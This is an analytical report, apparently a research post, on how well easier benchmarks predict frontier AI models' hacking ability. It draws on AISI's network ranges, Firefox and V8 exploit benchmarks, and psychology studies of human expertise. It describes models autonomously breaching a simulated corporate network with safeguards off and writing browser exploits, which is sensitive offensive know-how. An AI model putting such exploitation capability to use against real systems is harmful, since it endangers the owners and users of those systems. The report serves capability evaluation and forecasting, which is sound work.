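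Results on the easier range did not predict which model would do best on the harder one. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on The Last Ones than any other model in AISI's comparison, including Claude Mythos 5. Sol solved nothing on the next range. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its failures don't establish that it was incapable of solving the range.

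A forecaster who then extended AISI's trend would have made the opposite mistake and underestimated the next model. OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at most about two months later. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and each doubling adds 0.7 to the log-odds of success, two months of progress should multiply the odds by about 1.35. If Sol's true success rate was 10%, the forecast for GPT-6 Astra would have been 13%, but it solved every run it completed.

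Single-skill tests gave almost no sign of such a large difference. In Irregular's comparison of the two models, Sol averaged 94% on network tasks and Astra 100%. A small difference in success at each step can become a large one over a long attack. A model with a 94% chance of success at each step would finish a 32-step attack about 14% of the time, while one with a 99.7% chance would finish 91% of the time. This is only an illustration, because Irregular's tasks aren't the steps of Zero Energy, which has no fixed number of steps. Irregular's complete scenarios, on which Astra roughly doubled Sol's average, were a much clearer sign of the difference.

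The jump could also reflect an ability that the earlier tests hadn't required. AISI observed both Astra models treating the network as an open research problem. They proposed explanations, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on any earlier range. The Last Ones had a planted route, so a model could finish it by recognizing known weaknesses and using them in order. If Zero Energy could be solved only through original research, even a high score on The Last Ones would do little to predict whether a model could solve it.

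If accumulated small errors caused Sol's failures, testers could have predicted the jump by measuring single-step reliability more precisely, using many more tasks near the model's limit. If Sol lacked the ability to do research, only tasks that require research would have revealed it. The published results don't show which explanation is right, because AISI's comparison doesn't break Sol's failed attempts into steps the way it does for The Last Ones.

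AISI's forecasts have been too low more than once. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 outpaced its 4.7-month doubling time. Thesis9 reports that the institute repeatedly revised its forecasts upward during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. We would expect random errors to lead to some revisions in each direction, so repeated upward revisions suggest that AISI's method was slow to take in new evidence or that the doubling time itself was getting shorter.

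It is unclear how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and AISI doesn't give an estimate. Building a secure network and breaking into one are different jobs, so the comparison in some news coverage between five months of building and five hours of hacking doesn't show how much harder it is. To place Zero Energy on the same scale as other tasks, AISI would need to know how long human experts take to solve it.

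### The conditions of the test

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A configuration error also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had intended them to reach only by first breaking into other machines, though they still had no login details. AISI describes this as effectively "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold inside the network. The Zero Energy results therefore provide little evidence about breaking into a company from outside. The error affects the comparison with The Last Ones less, because attackers there also start with access to the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

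Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked poorly inside the simulation, and that the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. These differences could make the attack easier or harder, since a larger network offers an attacker more ways in but also more to search through.

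Zero Energy differed most from a well-run company in that it had no defenders. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would give a security team a long time to notice the attack. Success without defenders may not carry over to a network that has them, because staying hidden is a separate skill, and Irregular found almost no progress in it from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

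A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the attack could improve these results, which AISI calls "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI hasn't yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so it is unknown whether the jump was specific to OpenAI's models.

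## Exploits for real software

AISI built Zero Energy to be attacked, though it planted no route through the network. Ordinary software isn't designed to be exploited, so a given flaw may have no working exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 898 past flaws in real programs. Wang, Schiller and colleagues told Epoch AI they estimate that only 60 to 70% of these flaws let an attacker run code, so a model's failure on one of the others isn't evidence that it lacks skill.

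Real flaws also lack human solve times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning a published flaw into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. That estimate is too vague to place a flaw on the same scale as a CTF challenge.

### Heelan's six scenarios

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes a January 2026 experiment by the security researcher Sean Heelan. Heelan gave agents based on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a new flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. The flaw had no public exploit that the models could have memorized. Heelan set six scenarios with different goals and protections, and allowed most runs 30 million tokens.

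The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50.

Heelan warned that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as most exploits written by people do. Heelan thought models would probably be able to write exploits for the larger engines "either now or in the near future", but said nobody could be sure without trying.

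The next model in the series, Opus 4.6, almost always failed when Anthropic tried it on Firefox. Mythos Preview usually succeeded two months later. Anyone who expected Opus 4.6 to exploit Firefox based on the QuickJS results alone would have been wrong, but those results were an early warning that a later model would.

### Firefox: two exploits against 181

In early 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). But exploiting flaws turned out to be a very different skill from finding them. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

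Anthropic then turned the task into a benchmark. It sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 groups and ran five trials starting from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, a model had to run code that copied a secret file. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, which normally limits what an attacker can do after a successful exploit. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more trials.

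Mythos Preview exploited fewer different flaws than these counts suggest. Anthropic found that nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws, whichever group of crashes they started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws, Mythos Preview's full success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page by hugobowne that transcribes Anthropic's charts. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, and not reliably.

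An attacker needs only one working exploit, so the 181 successes are a fair measure of the danger. They are a weaker measure of general skill, because the attempts were more like repeated tries at a few tasks than tries at 250 separate tasks.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better without the two flaws, making at least partial progress in 12% of trials, compared with 4.4% when they were available. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet recognized the two flaws as the most promising but couldn't exploit them, and explored the others more thoroughly when those two were removed.

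### Did the easier scores give any warning?

The public benchmarks revealed little of the gap. Cybench was already saturated, and CyberGym showed only a moderate difference. CyberGym consists of 1,507 past flaws in open-source software. The model gets a description of each flaw and must write an input that triggers it, but doesn't have to write an exploit.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Increase in the odds of success |
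|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 100% | 100% | None |
| CyberGym | 67% | 83% | 2.4-fold |
| ExploitGym | 1.7% (15 of 898) | 17.5% (157 of 898) | 12-fold |
| Firefox, full exploits | 0.8% | 72.4% | About 325-fold |

A forecaster who knew Opus 4.6's Firefox result and both models' CyberGym scores, and raised the odds 2.4-fold, would have predicted a success rate of about 2% for Mythos Preview on Firefox, or five exploits in 250 trials. The true gap in CyberGym scores may have been even smaller, because Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6.

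The increase on ExploitGym is much smaller than on Firefox, probably because ExploitGym covers hundreds of flaws, so two of them can't dominate the result. It is still far larger than one would expect from CyberGym. Public scores couldn't have shown this in advance because ExploitGym appeared only in May. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it in April.

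Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in an internal Anthropic test. They ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many. It also caused a handful at the third and fourth levels and took full control of ten programs, the fifth level. If its lead had been no larger at the higher levels, it would have caused only about two crashes above the second level.

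Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym as saturated but still uses the Firefox test. The results for later models show how much information a test loses when it gives credit for partial success.

| Model | At least partial control | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% |

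Opus 5 and Mythos 5 gained partial control almost equally often, but Mythos 5 wrote 221 full exploits and Opus 5 wrote 131. Opus 5 also gained partial control slightly more often than Mythos Preview but wrote 50 fewer full exploits. Partial success was more useful as an early warning than as a way to compare models. Opus 4.8 gained at least partial control in more than two thirds of its trials but rarely finished an exploit. Opus 5, a later model, finished one in more than half of its trials.

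### ExploitBench: how far each model gets

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures partial success in more detail. It uses 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal protections on. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, so professionals get paid for these tasks. The model receives the developers' fix, which reveals where the flaw is. Automatic checks then record which of 16 capabilities the model demonstrates, from reaching the flawed code to running its own code.

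Each model had three attempts per flaw. The table counts the flaws for which at least one attempt reached each stage.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Gained control beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
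| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first stage doesn't distinguish the models. The second ranks Mythos Preview first but understates its lead. If all models shared one slope, as METR found for software tasks, Mythos Preview's odds of success would exceed GPT-5.5's by the same factor at every stage. Mythos Preview's odds of triggering a flaw were about five times as high. Given GPT-5.5's two successes beyond the sandbox, we would expect about eight from Mythos Preview, but it had 21. But GPT-5.5's count is small enough for luck to matter. If it would normally succeed on five flaws, the forecast for Mythos Preview rises to 16.

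Even scores on AISI's expert-level puzzles did not predict this gap, since GPT-5.5 did slightly better on them than Mythos Preview. ExploitGym suggests that the protections caused it. In its main test, which switched them off, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of 185 V8 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 27. In ExploitBench, with protections on, the counts were 18 and 0. However, the two benchmarks use different flaws and limits, and Lee and Brumley used the public version of GPT-5.5, whose safeguards may have lowered its score. AISI may also have tested an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

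A larger budget would probably not have closed the gap, because the weaker models stopped making progress at many different points rather than mainly at the 300-turn limit. Reminders to keep going raised the number of flaws for which GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. In OpenAI's own Codex software, GPT-5.5 completed one exploit.

The type of flaw strongly affected how far the public models got, but mattered much less for Mythos Preview, which succeeded on several types. A difficulty ranking based on those weaker models would therefore have poorly predicted which flaws Mythos Preview could exploit.

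### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI used the same 41 flaws in their July 2026 test. Kimi K3 completed no exploits, while the leading US models completed 20 on average. With credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

A score of 32% with no completed exploits fits the pattern in Anthropic's results for its own models, each of which made 410 attempts.

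| Model | ExploitBench score | Complete exploits in 410 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 |

Partial scores seem to predict complete exploits fairly well once results from stronger models are available for comparison, although the two teams may have calculated their scores slightly differently. No one could have known from the first two rows alone that the number of complete exploits would rise so steeply between partial scores of 40% and 70%.

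Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, in one of ten attempts. It could complete a long attack on a weakly defended network but apparently couldn't exploit a single flaw in a hardened browser engine. Its failure on all 41 flaws doesn't prove that it was incapable, since a model with a 7% chance of exploiting each one would still fail on all of them about one time in 20.

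### Do developers publish only their best cases?

Developers choose which successes to publicize, and a success is hard to interpret without the number of failures. For example, Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. This is less of a problem for the Firefox comparison because Anthropic published the number of trials and disclosed that the results depended on two flaws. Anthropic also reported failures. For instance, Mythos Preview found a flaw in software that runs virtual machines but couldn't write a working exploit for it.

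The academic benchmarks are only partly independent of the developers. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that Anthropic ran the Claude trials on ExploitBench and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify. Anthropic also ran the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials on ExploitGym, which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote. In Anthropic's later ExploitGym tests, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

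The joint government test is stronger evidence. The leading US models averaged 20 complete exploits, close to the 18 that Mythos Preview achieved in Anthropic's runs. The governments didn't name the models, which may have been newer than Mythos Preview, but their result makes it unlikely that Anthropic's figure came from favorable testing.

Memorized exploits may also inflate scores, because both benchmarks use publicly known flaws. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Mythos Preview sometimes referred to published instructions when attacking old Linux flaws. To guard against memorization, Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency), all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12, though this was again Anthropic's own test.

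Outside evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos, compared with 22 with Opus 4.6. But in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in writing exploits, but that a surge in spending on searches could explain much of the rise in reported vulnerabilities.

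Three months before Anthropic published its Firefox counts, Heelan proposed that developers counter selective reporting by stating how many tokens they spent attacking hard, real targets and how many exploits resulted, even if none did.

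## How people become expert, and whether AI follows the same path

Testers rank hacking tasks by how hard they are for people, from school puzzles to browser exploits. A task counts as "expert" because few people can do it, or because those who can have trained for years. Using this scale to predict a model's results assumes that human skill grows in a regular way and that AI skill grows in the same order. Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied how people become skilled, mostly in telegraphy, physics, chess and other games, but only a few studies cover hackers.

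### What experts see

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner chess positions for five seconds each, then asked them to rebuild each position from memory. The table gives the average number of pieces they placed correctly on the first try.

| Player | Middle-game positions (24 to 26 pieces) | Endgame positions (12 to 15 pieces) |
|---|---|---|
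| Master | 16 | 8 |
| Strong amateur | 8 | 7 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 |

When the researchers placed the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, so the master didn't just have a better memory. All three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember "chunks", which are familiar groups of pieces. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but the moves they consider are better.

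This suggests that skill grows gradually, since a player can learn chunks one at a time and no single chunk makes an amateur a master. But the results also show that a simpler test can fail to reveal a large difference in skill. The master beat the amateur by eight pieces on middle games but by only one on endgames.

With one player at each level, the exact numbers mean little. The result for random positions was also corrected slightly by a 1996 analysis of many such experiments, described in Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. It found that experts keep a slight advantage even in random positions, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

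Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, found a difference that looks more like one of kind than of degree. Eight PhD students and eight undergraduates sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved similar objects, such as blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even if they looked nothing alike. The PhD students also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, so ranking the groups by speed would have put the undergraduates ahead.

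Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems, some of which involved the same objects but required different physical laws. A novice sorted them by object, and a professor sorted all but one by law. A fourth-year undergraduate used both criteria, recognizing the force problems but splitting them into three groups by object. This is evidence against a sudden switch from sorting by object to sorting by law, though it comes from only one student. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the exercise with three large classes and found a much wider range of expertise among beginners than the original study suggested.

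Hacking tests could also reward people for recognizing surface features. A beginner who sees a login form may try a standard attack on the database behind it, because earlier login forms had that flaw. This works as long as forms that look alike have the same flaw, as they may in practice puzzles. A test made of such puzzles gives the same score to someone who has memorized the cue and someone who understands the attack. Testers could tell the two apart with puzzles that look alike but have different flaws, and these wouldn't need to be expert-level.

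### The five-stage model

The best-known theory of stages comes from the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, and *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (2004) summarizes it. One quality changes at each stage:

- **Novices** follow fixed rules regardless of the situation. A novice hacker might run the same scan on every server.
- **Advanced beginners** also draw on situations they have met before.
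- **Competent** people see a situation as a whole instead of as separate parts.
- **Proficient** people decide by intuition instead of analysis.
- **Experts** become absorbed in the work and stop monitoring themselves.

If people moved through such stages, test results at one stage might be poor predictors of results at the next, because the learner would be working differently. But the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy object that there is no empirical evidence for the stages. To support them, researchers would need to show that several abilities change together at certain points, with few people between stages. Cases like the undergraduate who sorted partly by object and partly by law are hard for the theory to explain.

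Researchers later debated whether experts still think analytically. The Dreyfus brothers had written that "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions" when things are proceeding normally. Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) accuse Gobet of ignoring that condition, and Gobet (2018) defends his summary as fair. Whoever is right, the condition makes the theory less useful for hacking, because an attack on a hardened browser rarely proceeds normally. Even a defender of the theory would expect the attacker to stop and analyze.

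AISI's four levels don't depend on this theory, because testers can divide a continuous scale into bands as teachers divide exam marks into grades.

### Plateaus, and how averages hide them

In the 1890s, William Bryan and Noble Harter tracked people learning to receive telegraph messages. The learners improved, plateaued, then improved again. Bryan and Harter thought this happened because operators first listened for single letters and could get faster only after learning to hear larger patterns. A post on a mailing list for hearing researchers, *Re* (2002), praises the data but calls the plateaus statistically "more in the eye of the beholder".

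Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) note in *Refining the Law of Practice* that plateaus tend to disappear in laboratory experiments, where people can rest and be taught the best strategy at the start. This fits the telegraph explanation. If a plateau is time spent stuck with an inferior method, teaching the better method should remove the plateau.

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists described practice with smooth curves. Two formulas competed to describe the average time *T* that a person needs for a task after *N* rounds of practice:

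Power law: *T* = *α* + *βN*^−*r*

Exponential law: *T* = *α* + *βe*^−*rN*

Here *α* is the best time the person can reach, *β* is the time that practice can remove, and *r* is the speed of learning. Each round of practice removes a constant share of the remaining time above *α* under the exponential law, and a shrinking share under the power law.

In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that the power law fitted better in all 15 experiments they examined. But they had averaged the results over participants, which changes the shape of the learning curve. Suppose two people both start 100 seconds above their best time, and one cuts the excess by half in each session while the other cuts it by a tenth. Their average excess falls by 30% in the first session but by only 12% in the sixth, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The average makes learning appear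 to slow down, although each person's rate is constant. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted the curves separately for each person and condition in 17 data sets, and the exponential law fitted better in most cases.

Evans and colleagues, who include Heathcote, later added a delay to the formula, because some people improve slowly at first:

*T* = *α* + *β*(*τ* + 1) / (*τ* + *e*^*rN*)

When the delay *τ* is zero, this is the ordinary exponential law. With a delay of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1, a learner closes 8% of the initial gap to their best time in the first ten rounds, 16% in the next ten and 24% in the ten after that, though progress later slows. A forecast based on only the first ten rounds would have been far too low. Evans and colleagues found that the delayed exponential law fit best for most of the tasks they examined. This shows that slow starts are common in people,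 but the data are response times on practiced tasks, so they don't show how long a model's slow start might last.

### Dips before leaps

Gray and Lindstedt argue in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017) that the irregularities in individual learning curves deserve study. In their view, a dip can mean that someone is trying a new method, and a leap that the method has worked.

*Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries* (Destefano and Gray, 2016) gives examples from Space Fortress, a video game psychologists built for research. Nine students each played 248 games over 31 hours of play. Their average score rose in a smooth curve, but no individual player's curve had that shape.

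One player's score was flat from hour 15 to hour 18, fell in hour 19 and jumped in hour 20. In hour 19 the player flew worse and missed more shots, but destroyed as many enemies as before. Destefano and Gray infer that the player was practicing a new flight path that allowed them to wait until a mine appeared, destroy it at once and then finish off the fortress. The player used this method far more often in hour 20.

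In game 74 the same player had tried destroying the fortress so quickly that mines never appeared. This lowered the score by about 2,000 points, roughly a fifth of the usual total, and the player gave it up immediately. Another player discovered after 25 hours that most mines could help destroy the fortress, a trick the game's designers hadn't anticipated.

A forecaster who extended either player's curve from just before a discovery would have missed the leap. But Destefano and Gray chose these cases afterward, using an algorithm to find sudden changes and then looking for explanations, so we can't tell from them how often a dip occurs without a leap following it.

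### What this means for average success rates

Most published results on AI hacking are averages over tasks, attempts or several models. The practice studies suggest caution about drawing conclusions from the shape of curves based on these averages.

Suppose a test has ten hard tasks, and models go from always failing each task to always solving it between one release and the next. If models start solving one more task every two months, the average success rate rises steadily for 20 months. If they start solving seven in the same month, the average jumps from zero to 70%. Progress on each task is equally abrupt in both cases, but the averages differ because of how the testers spaced the tasks' difficulty. The late rise on Irregular's hard tasks could therefore mean that many of them needed about the same level of ability.

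In METR's data on software tasks, a model's attempts at a given task usually all succeed or all fail. This suggests that models often go from failing a task to solving it suddenly, even when their average success rate rises smoothly. A forecaster therefore can't use the average to predict which task models will solve next.

Averaging over models hides how well the best one performs, which matters because an attacker would use that one. If one of three leading models solves 90% of the hard tasks and the others solve none, the average is 30%.

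Averages also hide declines on individual tasks, and in AISI's tests newer models did worse than their predecessors on some tasks. A decline in a Space Fortress player's score might signal a coming leap, because the player was practicing a new method. A released model has finished its training, and its declines could come from any change its developer made, so they shouldn't be treated as signs of a leap.

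### How hackers work

The few studies of professional hackers are small and mostly rely on interviews. In 2018 Daniel Votipka and colleagues published interviews with 25 software testers and "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws with permission. The two groups followed similar steps in their searches. Votipka and colleagues attributed their different results largely to experience, which had given the hackers more knowledge of security. If they are right, someone who knows the right procedure may still be far from expert, and a checklist or a good scaffold wouldn't make up for the missing knowledge.

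Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, observed and questioned 16 people who analyze compiled programs. They found three phases:

1. **Overview:** the analyst gets a rough idea of what the program does.
2. **Scanning of components:** the analyst looks through the parts that seem relevant.
3. **Focused experiments:** the analyst tests specific guesses.

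In the first two phases, analysts usually read the code without running it, and in the last they ran it. Experience mattered in every phase, but in different ways.

Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues compared 39 novices with 33 experts as they analyzed two unfamiliar programs, recording 16,325 minutes of work, or almost four hours per person. The researchers started from the idea that experts waste less time on code that doesn't matter, rather than reading each piece faster. This would be similar to de Groot's finding that chess masters consider better moves rather than more moves.

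If knowing where to look is a large part of expertise, many hacking tests don't measure that part. CyberGym gives the model a description of the flaw, and ExploitBench gives it the fix, which reveals where the flaw is. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), another interview study, examines how professionals choose targets and attacks and deal with uncertainty. Most of these choices are already made in a beginner's CTF challenge, but Zero Energy left them to the model.

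These studies can't show whether hackers improve smoothly or in stages, because each covered people at one point in their careers. No one seems to have followed hackers from beginner to expert and tested them along the way.

### Are years of experience a measure of skill?

AISI defines its levels partly by years of experience, and an expert has more than ten. K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied experts, argued that time on the job is a poor guide to ability. Many people stop improving once their work is good enough. To keep improving, they need deliberate practice, which means exercises aimed at a particular weakness, with quick feedback. In 1991 Ericsson and a colleague proposed that researchers identify experts by measuring their performance on tasks typical of the field.

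Some evidence from medicine suggests that more experience doesn't always bring better performance. Lynette's *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off?* cites a review in which 32 studies linked older doctors to worse results, while only one found that all outcomes improved with age. Other analyses suggest that middle-aged doctors may do slightly better than young ones. Age isn't the same as experience, and older doctors may treat sicker patients or have trained before newer methods existed. Still, these data don't support the claim that a doctor with 20 years of practice is reliably better than one with ten.

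In security, someone who has run routine scans for 15 years may be unable to solve an "expert" task that a dedicated contest player can solve after four years. This means that "more than ten years" is a loose description of a task, even if AISI's tasks are in the right order. Testers would have to try the tasks on people to find out who can do them.

Measuring skill in years of experience also exaggerates the distance between the upper levels. If a person closes a fifth of the remaining gap to their best possible performance each year, as under the exponential law, they will have closed 49% of the gap after three years and 89% after ten. The seven years from apprentice to expert therefore add 40 points, less than the first three years did, and all later years together add at most 11. If hacking skill grows anything like this, we shouldn't expect AI to take longer over the later levels just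 because people do. The short lag between models' success on AISI's apprentice tasks and their success on its expert tasks is consistent with this.

### Early success and later success in people

In sport and chess, most of the top young performers do not become top adult performers. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 adult top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. Of all the athletes who competed internationally as juniors or adults, nearly 90% did so at only one of the two ages. The share is about the same for chess players who ranked in the world's top ten under 14 or as adults.

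The same percentages show that early success strongly predicts adult success, even though most athletes who succeed as adults come from the much larger group that didn't have it. If 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally, these figures imply that 180 of them will also do so as adults, along with about 460 of the other 99,000. A junior international has an 18% chance of competing internationally as an adult, compared with less than 0.5% for everyone else.

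Güllich and colleagues agree that early performance predicts later performance for most people, citing studies with more than a million participants. The relationship reverses only at the very top, where world-class adults had on average performed worse when young than those just below them. The world-class adults had also practiced more disciplines and improved more slowly. Güllich and colleagues hypothesize that trying several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them, make them better learners, or protect them from burnout and injury.

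The parallel with AI is loose, because a 14-year-old has years to improve and a released model does not. It applies best to developers. A company whose current model leads on easy tests is a reasonable bet to lead on hard ones later, but when there are many competitors, a different company may well lead.

### Would a model learn in the same order?

Chase and Simon's memory test is a good measure of chess skill in people because years of play improve both recall and playing strength. An ordinary computer would get a perfect score, even on random positions, without being programmed with the rules of chess. Its recall doesn't come from playing, so its score isn't evidence of how well it plays.

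Whether easy hacking tasks have the same weakness depends on why people who can do hard tasks can usually do easy ones too. Often the hard task includes the easy one. For example, neither a person nor a model can exploit a flaw without being able to trigger it. In other cases, neither skill depends on the other, and people have both only because they learned them in the same job, so a model may have one without the other.

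The way models are trained also gives reason to expect them to learn easy tasks before hard ones. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success, and a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has less than a 2% chance of including a success. This training therefore works best on tasks just within the model's reach, as deliberate practice does. Models generally solved the easier tasks first on AISI's levels and on Cybench, which is consistent with this explanation.

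Language models, however, read expert material from the start of training, and may process research papers and beginners' tutorials in the same week. A person reaches advanced cryptography only after years of simpler work, if ever. People also struggle to keep a long program in mind because their working memory holds only about five chunks. Models don't share that limit, though their working memory can also fill up.

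Studies since 2025 that compare people and models task by task mostly support the sceptics. Kordi and colleagues, OSWorld 2.0 and *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* all found tasks whose difficulty differed between models and people. But most of these comparisons involve short questions or a narrow range of difficulty, where the order of difficulty is least reliable even for people, so they are weak evidence against the broad order from beginner puzzles to attacks on networks.

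When people use AI, their success on easy tasks can also stop predicting success on hard ones. Chatbots seemed to help the novices in RAND's trial only with the easiest attack chain. These novices had answers to the early questions without the practice people normally need to find them.

Irregular's evasion result is the clearest sign that models lack this shared source of skill. Professional attackers have to learn both to break into networks and to avoid notice, so we would expect the two skills to improve together. Yet OpenAI's models got much better at finding and exploiting flaws without improving at evasion. A forecaster who inferred Astra's ability to stay hidden from its perfect exploitation score, as one might for a person, would have greatly overestimated it.
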